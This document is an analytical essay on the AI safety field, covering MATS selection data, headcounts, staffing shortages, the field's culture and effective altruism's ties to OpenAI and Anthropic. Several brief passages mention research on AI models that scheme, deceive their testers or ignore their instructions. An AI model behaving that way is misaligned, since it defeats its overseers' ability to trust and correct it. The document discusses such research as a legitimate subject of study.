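Suppose a physics graduate who has taught themselves machine learning applied for the summer 2026 programme. They had to describe their background and motivation by 18 January, rank a set of AI risks and choose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model then screened the form. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results for the whole pool:

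| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a further test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

The biggest cut came before any mentor had read an application. Language models graded the applicants' materials, and for the empirical track MATS combined the grades like this:

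score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical grade came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. Relevance was 1 for research experience directly relevant to the projects on offer, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.60 for anything more distant. If the physicist earned 80 out of 100 for research skills and 70 for everything else, and MATS judged their physics distant, they would score 59. Someone with the same grades and directly relevant experience would score 75.

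Applicants who got through then chose mentors, who read their applications, tested or interviewed them, and ranked the ones they wanted. References from AI safety organisations predicted success better than any other kind. Relying on them makes sense for a mentor with little time, but the physicist probably knew no one who could write such a reference.

MATS (2026) examined how well its selection process picks good researchers by comparing earlier fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on an online coding test predicted who got in but did not correlate with mentors' later ratings. This is partly a statistical effect, because most people who got in had done well on the test, so their scores differed little. MATS still recommended giving the test less weight,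 and described selection from applications as "fundamentally noisy". Many of the people it narrowly rejects would probably do about as well as those it narrowly accepts.

Successful applicants heard in April and began in June, in Berkeley or London, or occasionally from home. Each fellow works on a project with their mentor, and a research manager helps them plan it and keep to the plan. Fellows who make good progress can apply for an extension, usually of six months or more, to finish a paper and look for work.

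The mentor's opinion matters a great deal at this last step. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate or the word of a colleague who had worked with them. A fellowship therefore works partly as a long job interview. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many candidates.

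### What MATS costs and where its alumni go

According to MATS, each fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. If everyone accepted their offer, the stipends and computing alone cost about $3.4 million. Costs are rising, as MATS offers technical fellows in the winter 2027 programme up to $16,000 a month for computing, or more than $40,000 over 12 weeks, and has started running three cohorts a year instead of two.

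Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million for the third MATS cohort and $1.2 million for the fourth, and later added $2.3 million for research expenses in the winter of 2024–25. MATS also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for donations it considers essential. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes the donors behind MATS and ARENA as a tight circle with ties to effective altruism. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

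According to MATS, about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. These organisations include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents to a survey of the first four cohorts were doing alignment research. Only 72 people answered, or 46% of those cohorts. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside that range, but alumni with good news have more reason to reply. MATS also listed three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team.

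A later survey asked what had helped and received 123 replies. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger CV had 30, professional contacts 24 and a mentor's reference 21. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful. Their answers suggest that fellows value being known to employers at least as much as what they learn.

These figures don't measure how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. In summer 2026, MATS left 63 people on a waiting list whom mentors had thought good enough to rank. It could find out more by checking in 18 months how many of them work in AI safety, compared with the fellows who only just got in. The groups would be small, so several programmes might need to pool their data. The comparison would also miss the effect on the best fellows, who may account for much of a programme's value. Marius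 Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says his organisation would not exist without MATS, but people that capable are also the most likely to have found another way into the field.

MATS defends itself by saying that it mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers quickly. If transformative AI is only a few years away, having a researcher start a year sooner is valuable even if they would have entered the field eventually. How quickly someone entered the field is also easier to test than whether they would ever have done so without MATS, because the date of a first job is usually public.

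### How many people work in the field

Most published estimates of how many people work on AI safety go back to one series of counts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists every organisation its author could find and estimates how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety. The estimates, which it calls intuitive guesses, are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research.

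| Date | Technical research | Policy, advocacy and other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| October 2026 | – | – | 2,000–3,000 |

The last row comes from a different source, an interview in which Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact estimated how many people work full time on "trying to make AI go well". That phrase is broader than the definition used for the earlier counts, so the table does not prove that the field doubled in a year. 80,000 Hours' figure of a few thousand is about as vague.

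The earlier counts also have problems. They leave out anyone who works on safety only part of the time, which is common at AI companies. The 2025 list includes 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, although one reader thought the real number was over 40. But the policy total counts the European AI Office, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, much of whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk. Readers of the 2022 version, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, mostly argued that its numbers for particular organisations were too high.

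The estimates for past years are less reliable than the 2025 count. To draw a graph, the author assumed that each organisation had always been its current size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This method put the total at about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was in the field then remembered no more than 30. Another reader noticed that each new version raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the 2025 count might also be missing a third to a half of technical researchers. The constant-size assumption explains some of those revisions, so the true shortfall is probably smaller.

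By this count, technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. That is fast for a research field, but one reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable grew by 30–40% a year. If both figures are right, AI risk research has grown while becoming a smaller part of AI research.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many recent entrants have no tie to effective altruism. Bergal's observation that newcomers since 2023 often come to AI safety directly is an informed impression. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the movement's student groups could hardly have supplied all the applicants. But many applicants never get a job in the field, and those who do may be the best connected.

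### The shortage of mentors, managers and operations staff

About 20 research fellowships expected a combined 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, roughly twice as many people as the 2025 count found in the whole field. Some fellowships are part-time, and some people complete more than one. Despite these numbers, the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that employers still complain of staff shortages.

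This is mostly because experienced people are scarce. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even an organisation with plenty of money may be able to hire only people who need little help. Managers told MATS that AI is making this worse. Experienced engineers notice and correct bad AI-written code, while beginners often accept it and someone later has to rewrite it. The managers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If they are right, programmes that train many beginners are preparing some of them for jobs that may soon disappear.

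MATS itself has had more mentors than it could use. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 researchers offered to mentor and asked for 223 fellows between them, when MATS expected to take about 80. This is consistent with what the managers said, because guiding a fellow for a few months is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years. It suggests that money and staff limited MATS's size more than the supply of mentors did, and that supervision is harder to find after the fellowship.

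Research managers could relieve some of the pressure on senior researchers. They help others plan and finish their work, and they do not need to be outstanding researchers themselves. There are also only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them quite junior.

Operations jobs, such as running a programme or hiring staff, attract hundreds of applicants, but employers say almost none are suitable. An accountant or a lawyer can come from outside the field, but someone who runs a fellowship has to judge which research matters, so employers usually want people who already know it. Most of those people are young, and most experienced managers on the job market know little about AI risk. One vacancy can delay several other hires, because an organisation without a head of operations may be unable to take on more researchers.

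The training programmes helped to cause this gap. They select for research skill, and most people prove themselves to employers through a fellowship, so a good organiser with no talent for research has no obvious way into the field. Many student organisers also want to become researchers, partly because research pays better. In 2026 Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, began to address the gap by opening a three-month residency for 15 to 30 people who want to run projects, and MATS (2026) added a track for founders and field-builders.

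Employers may be asking for too much. Good managers often learn a new field within weeks, but an organisation that insists on years of interest in AI risk will reject most of them. The evidence for the shortage comes largely from people who run or once took part in training programmes, and it rests on a few dozen interviews and many anecdotes. Data on how long posts stay vacant or why searches fail would be more convincing, but nobody has published any for the whole field.

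### Ahmed and colleagues on shared beliefs

The same few programmes, funders and websites introduce most newcomers to the field, so newcomers could pick up a set of beliefs along with the skills. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined this possibility in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), asking how the field develops and maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits.

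Ahmed and co-authors call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. In their account, it formed when people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk came together. The article opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed and several co-authors worked, attributes the community's continuing influence on the wider debate about AI to this spread.

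The article describes four sites where the community forms and spreads its ideas. The first is online forums and career advice. On LessWrong, members vote on posts, and votes from well-regarded members count for more. A newcomer who wants a good reputation learns which arguments win approval as well as how to write clearly about a technical subject. Career advice that starts from a ranking of problems works similarly, because someone who asks how to get a useful job receives an argument about which work is useful.

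In the second, AI forecasting, people learn to put a probability on a claim and revise it when new evidence arrives, which is a valuable skill in any subject. They also get used to asking when human-level AI will arrive, and may stop asking whether "human-level AI" is a sensible way to describe the future. But forecasts have one protection against groupthink, because events can prove them wrong. Many forecasters in this community expected fast progress when most other people did not, and so far they have been closer to the truth.

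Students pick up assumptions about what counts as a danger from research papers. To test whether a model "schemes", for example, a researcher has to decide which behaviour would show a hidden plan, and a student who learns to run the experiment usually learns that definition too. Transformer cites a group of researchers who warned that studies of scheming could repeat the mistakes of attempts to teach language to apes about 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. The critics wanted better experiments because they thought the risk from scheming was serious.

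The sponsor of a prize competition chooses the question and the judges. To win, entrants have to write in terms the judges will take seriously, even when the sponsor is paying for disagreement, as the Future Fund did when it offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI.

This is a convincing account of how beliefs could spread, but a description of a community's habits cannot show how many people changed their minds because of those habits. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read the forums and apply for the fellowships. Members can also agree because they have looked at the same good evidence. Ahmed and colleagues described the community and did not try to settle whether its beliefs are true.

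MATS's data show how selection can produce agreement before teaching begins. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares how applicants ordered AI risks with a reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants closest to that order and 3.8% of the fifth furthest from it. Most of the difference arose before applications reached the mentors. Knowledge could explain much of it, since people who have studied the subject will tend both to give the expected answer and to have better skills. But on this measure, an applicant who has studied the subject carefully and disagrees with the reference order would look the same as one who knows nothing about it.

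Some people in the field complain that MATS gives too little weight to whether applicants believe AI is dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that by the end of a programme half the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. He thinks fellows who do not care about the danger will be drawn by money into jobs that make AI more capable. Others reply that someone can build excellent tools for safety researchers without sharing their fears, and that mentors now need good engineers more than new ideas. If Habryka is even roughly right, the programmes pass on beliefs less effectively than the theory of an epistemic community would suggest, at least to recent fellows.

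### Forums, journals and ties to universities

Critics who call the field closed to outsiders say its researchers publish in the wrong places, keep away from universities, and draw their funders, employers and friends from one small circle.

Much of the early work appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site for researchers. To join the Forum, authors must earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. In 2023, David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They said that the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy.

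The best argument for informal publication is speed. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, and Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. A forum post can get detailed criticism in a day. AI risk research is less unusual here than it looks, since machine-learning researchers now read most important papers as preprints, long before any conference accepts them. Formal review has also become less reliable. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and some reviewers have handed it to chatbots.

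The established venues are not neutral either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the First Monday issue in which Ahmed's article appeared, who argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. AI companies influence their own staff more directly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched draft papers for unflattering implications, and that most of their comments were about appearances. Researchers outside the companies can publish unwelcome results on a forum without asking permission.

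Informal criticism is fast, but it comes mostly from people who already read the forum. Specialists in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a neural network, ignore existing research and rediscover old methods, a problem that a reviewer from their field would have caught. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the subject misguided and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Google DeepMind later cut back some of its work in the area. When a small group of funders and employers favours one kind of research, many trainees learn it at once, and the field loses more if the choice turns out to be wrong.

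The field's ties to universities have grown stronger. Krueger says most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until recently, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Saphra now calls safety research an extremely popular topic with students. The 2025 count of the field lists more than a dozen university groups, at institutions from Berkeley to Peking University. Researchers still leave for better-funded organisations, since universities cannot afford to train the largest models and often cannot get full access to them.

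The third part of the complaint, about a small circle, is the hardest to answer. Transformer gives the example of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and has hired people from AI companies, Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. The centre's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith. The ties make it easier to share information and hire quickly, but a researcher may hesitate to criticise an organisation that could employ or fund them next year.

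In 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 people who work on AI safety and found them more divided than outsiders might expect on questions such as how AI could cause a catastrophe and what to do about it. Several named insularity as one of the movement's mistakes. The sample is too small to show how common each view is, but it is good evidence that the community has no single doctrine. Its members agree most that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, which is the belief that brought them together, and newcomers are least likely to hear that belief challenged.

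### The split from AI ethics

Gebru's complaint that the movement draws attention away from present harms is common in AI ethics, the field that studies those harms and has its own conferences. Some safety researchers dismiss ethics work as too narrow or not technical enough to matter for humanity's future.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways the two sides deal with each other. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to discuss their differences, or share a conference while talking past each other. The fourth, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend, is to state the disagreements openly and look for problems both sides want to solve.

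To find such problems, they collected the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. Software grouped the papers by shared words and topics, and the researchers then classified the risks and remedies by hand. Ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety papers with dangers that more capable systems might bring. But people in both fields were concerned about systems that nobody can inspect, results that other researchers cannot reproduce, and weak governance.

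Researchers with different concerns can share work when they face the same problem. A method that reveals why a model reached its answer could help both a person whom a bank has refused a loan and a developer who suspects that a model is deceiving its testers. The two may still need different methods, because the developer's method has to work on a model that may be deceptive, which isn't a concern with the bank's model. Abstracts also tend to describe problems in general terms, which makes two papers look more alike than they are.

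Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect AI ethics and AI safety papers in different ways, which shows how far apart the two fields remain. All the ethics papers came from two conferences. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and found the other 1,397 mainly through the websites of 35 organisations and of individual researchers. They left out blog posts, where much of the newest safety research appears, so their results apply best to the part of the field that already writes for outsiders. They also did not study whether people in the two fields work together or trust each other, and a list of common problems will not by itself create collaboration or trust.

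## Effective altruists at OpenAI and Anthropic

Many people who finish the training programmes take jobs at AI companies. Effective altruists had ties to two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, before most of the programmes existed. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and donors worried about AI risk were among Anthropic's first investors in 2021. People in and around the movement still disagree about whether these ties made the companies safer or mainly helped them grow.

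### The 2017 grant

OpenAI was a non-profit just over a year old when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. It would give $10 million a year for three years, for OpenAI to spend as it chose, and Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. The money was a donation, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership and not simply from the money.

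The argument depended on the forecast that had moved AI to the top of Open Philanthropy's list a year earlier. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined leading researchers and advanced work with an explicit aim of building transformative AI. Close involvement with one of them might lead to more safety research there and make the subject more respectable elsewhere. Because Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, it also thought a close relationship would help it respond to more possible futures than any single research project would.

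Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. At its launch OpenAI had stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved closer to this view. Open Philanthropy still expected some disagreements and hoped both sides would learn from them.

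The grant page also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations, and two of those advisers worked there.

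### Objections to the grant

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) pointed out that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had promised. Hoffman argued that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it was probably getting something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so people new to the field would take it as a strong recommendation. Hoffman added in the comments that the grant was also a mistake if $30 million was a lot of money to OpenAI, because it would help expand an organisation that increased AI risk.

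Commenters replied that OpenAI had famous founders and could already hire the people it wanted, so it had little need for a foundation's approval. One said she knew of nobody who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant. Hoffman was more worried about people who would arrive a year or more later. By 2018, 80,000 Hours had given its second-highest score to someone who became an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, so part of the movement did regard the company as a good place to reduce risk. But the presence of well-known safety researchers such as Amodei and Christiano could explain the score without the grant.

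In a later discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, effective altruists debated whether the grant had made OpenAI stronger. One commenter, who had looked through messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have had to raise its next round of funding before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more.

Another participant compared advanced AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. The figures were only an illustration, but they show why OpenAI's other resources matter:

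| Money available without the grant | Chance of at least one success | Chance with $30 million more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $300 million | 95% | 96% |

The grant could have mattered if much of the $1 billion pledge was slow to arrive, but it added almost nothing to OpenAI's chances if OpenAI could have drawn freely on that money. A commenter who had been on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, rejected the comparison because a good story and smaller technical milestones had been enough to keep investors funding Vicarious.

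The effect of the board seat is also hard to establish. The commenter who talked to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. No public evidence shows that OpenAI would have made any particular decision differently without Karnofsky.

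### The removal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever then lost their places on the board.

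Two of the four directors had documented ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Some investors and commentators alleged that effective altruists had removed Altman to slow AI down. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism. Press reports that the board had asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic made the theory more popular.

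Later evidence mostly contradicts the allegation. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust was the cause and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In *AI #141*, an edition of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets this testimony as confirming that the dispute was about Altman's honesty and management style, at least as Sutskever and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, saw them. He calls attempts to blame AI safety or effective altruism "almost entirely scapegoating".

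OpenAI published only a summary of the law firm's review, and Mowshowitz is sympathetic to the AI safety movement. The issues of honesty and safety also overlapped somewhat, because Toner later alleged that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. But there is no good evidence that the movement planned Altman's removal, or that Open Philanthropy's grant led to it.

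The episode weakened one argument for the grant, which was that Open Philanthropy hoped to influence OpenAI through its board. In 2023 the board could legally dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make the decision last once the staff and Microsoft, the largest investor, sided with him. Directors who worry about safety may therefore have the least power when a decision would cost employees and investors a great deal of money.

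### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei.

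Several founders had been interested in effective giving long before this. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells a story in which Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, shared a car to an event as doctoral students and spent the journey discussing how to find the charities that do the most good. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, summarises a New York Times investigation that traced Amodei's involvement with GiveWell back to 2008. In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a group that worked against tuberculosis in adults or one that vaccinated African children. He at first leaned towards the tuberculosis group because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, but he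 later changed his mind.

Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky married in 2017, and their wedding website said they were both "excited about effective altruism". Other founders of Anthropic were reportedly strongly interested in the movement when they lived together in San Francisco.

Anthropic's first outside money came from people in the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI risk research, led a $124 million investment round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. FTX and its sister company invested $500 million a year later, about 70% of what Anthropic had raised by then. Strom (2026) is right that this financial tie was large, but the article's title, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, exaggerates his role, because Anthropic already had its founders, its purpose and other investors when he arrived. FTX's bankruptcy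 estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors, so the movement gained nothing from their later rise in value.

Anthropic also brought people from the movement into its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The first five trustees included Matheny, Christiano and Zach Robinson, who soon afterwards became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

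Most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many of them from effective altruism. Senior people at Open Philanthropy followed. Karnofsky left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. According to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he planned to study which AI abilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe and how to detect them early. In early 2025 he joined Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, the company he had sought to influence from its board through the 2017 grant.

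### What the founders say about the movement now

Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he did not consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it was a bit outdated. Stock (2026) reports in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* that Dario denies any current affiliation.

Shultz does not believe the denials, given the couple's wedding website and the company's culture of giving. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Stock cites a former employee who recalled an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. Unsure whether the job depended on his answer, he said he would, but he resigned before he received any shares.

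These accounts are good evidence of where Anthropic came from but weaker evidence of who shapes it now. Most of its roughly 5,300 employees joined long after it was a small group of friends, and nobody has shown that any organisation in the movement directs its decisions. The denials are weak evidence too, because many people have dropped the label without changing their opinions. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. Anthropic's leaders also have practical reasons to distance themselves, including the FTX fraud and the Trump administration's attacks on the movement, which *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes.

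### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Like 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees arguments both for and against working at a leading AI company. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead the team that examined its main beliefs about AI. He then left to help Anthropic write the constitution for its AI model, Claude, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision and gives one of the fullest public accounts of the arguments on both sides.

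Carlsmith is an unusual defender of AI companies. He thinks the technology they are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He sees a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and he thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, governments would not let any of these companies try with present knowledge.

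He joined because he thinks a leading company can do some useful things better than outsiders can. It can study the most advanced models and publish what it learns, show the public examples of dangerous behaviour, set good standards for the industry and support sensible regulation. It could also use its own models to speed up safety research once they are capable enough. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value probably outweighs the harm it does by making the race faster. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. He acknowledges that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since they might have made OpenAI safer by staying there, or only made it stronger.

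Carlsmith also thinks that a job at a harmful company can be justified. An employee will usually strengthen whatever the employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But their own work can also do good, sometimes enough to outweigh that harm. He believes, for example, that the work of Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, two safety researchers at Anthropic, would be worthwhile even if the company did more harm than good.

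He takes several objections seriously:

- Most of the danger may come from models that ignore their instructions. A better constitution would not help much with those. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but he thinks badly written instructions could also cause a catastrophe, and that he is unusually well suited to improving them.
- Outsiders may be better placed to campaign for a halt to AI development, which companies have strong reasons to resist. He supports such a halt if governments can agree on a good version of it, but he thinks someone also has to work out how to make AI safe in the time it would buy.
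- Anthropic already employs a great many of the people who work on AI safety. This could encourage groupthink and make people outside the company reluctant to criticise it. Carlsmith accepts that he is making the problem worse.
- Employees may censor themselves. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, but he expects some informal pressure. He says that if he cannot do the public writing he wants, he will see that as a strong reason to leave.

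One reader commented that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that he could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently. Both readings are reasonable. Carlsmith grants most of the critics' premises about the danger, so his decision depends mainly on how much he thinks one careful person can change from inside the company.

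### The case against working there

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams 2026), published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, argues that effective altruists are too close to the AI industry to oppose it and too willing to let AI systems take control of the future. Williams wants "humanists" to lead the opposition instead. The investments, marriages and job moves of the past ten years make this closeness hard to dispute. It is less clear that it has made the movement unable to oppose the industry, since some people inside, including Carlsmith, say publicly that they would support stopping it. The claim that effective altruists are too willing to let AI take control is too broad if it applies to all of them, since Carlsmith took his job out of fear that AI will disempower humanity.

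The more common complaint is that safety-minded employees give a company skill and respectability while it speeds up the AI race. The chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* identifies a tension in trying to make highly capable AI safe by advancing it through leading companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human control.

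One of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over its approach to safety. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says Coxon left two months before his equity vested, and that more than 100 million people read his announcement within a day. Goertzel argues that Coxon had feared AI for years before joining the company, and that people in effective altruism helped him publicise his exit. Coxon's warning could still be right if this is true. But it would count against Williams's claim, because people in the movement would have helped organise opposition to the company with the closest ties to it.

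Anthropic says it wants to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture, but thinks the culture is still inadequate and that a company can be the best of the alternatives without being good enough.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

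Safety research is weak evidence of a company's priorities, because it can also make products more reliable and easier to sell. Giving up money or a lead over competitors for safety is much stronger evidence. Anthropic made such a decision in 2022, when it had a chatbot ready by the summer but chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. The delay suggests that Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted to avoid starting a race, but also that one company can do little to prevent a race by holding back.

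Anthropic has since become a leader in the race. Carlsmith mentions evidence that some early investors believed it had committed to not pushing the AI frontier forward. He thinks the company was sincerely reluctant to do so and later changed its mind, rather than broke a promise. If it did make a promise, he says, people should trust its other commitments less. He also doubts that anyone should rely on Anthropic to take steps that would seriously damage its business, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

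If Anthropic's "race to the top" argument is right, other companies should copy good practices, and outsiders can check whether they do. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. This partly supports the argument, though governments were asking for such policies at the same time. Critics complain that Anthropic later weakened its policy. One change removed the requirement that its protections against theft cover employees with access to the models. If competitors copy the weaker rules as readily as they copied the original policy, Anthropic's influence will be less helpful than the company hopes.

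Anthropic's lobbying is another test, because people who join to improve regulation should expect the company to support rules that would burden it. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's draft AI bill, leaked in October 2026, to be stronger than the main proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. This is disappointing for a company with so many safety-minded staff, although nobody outside it knows what it would have proposed without them.

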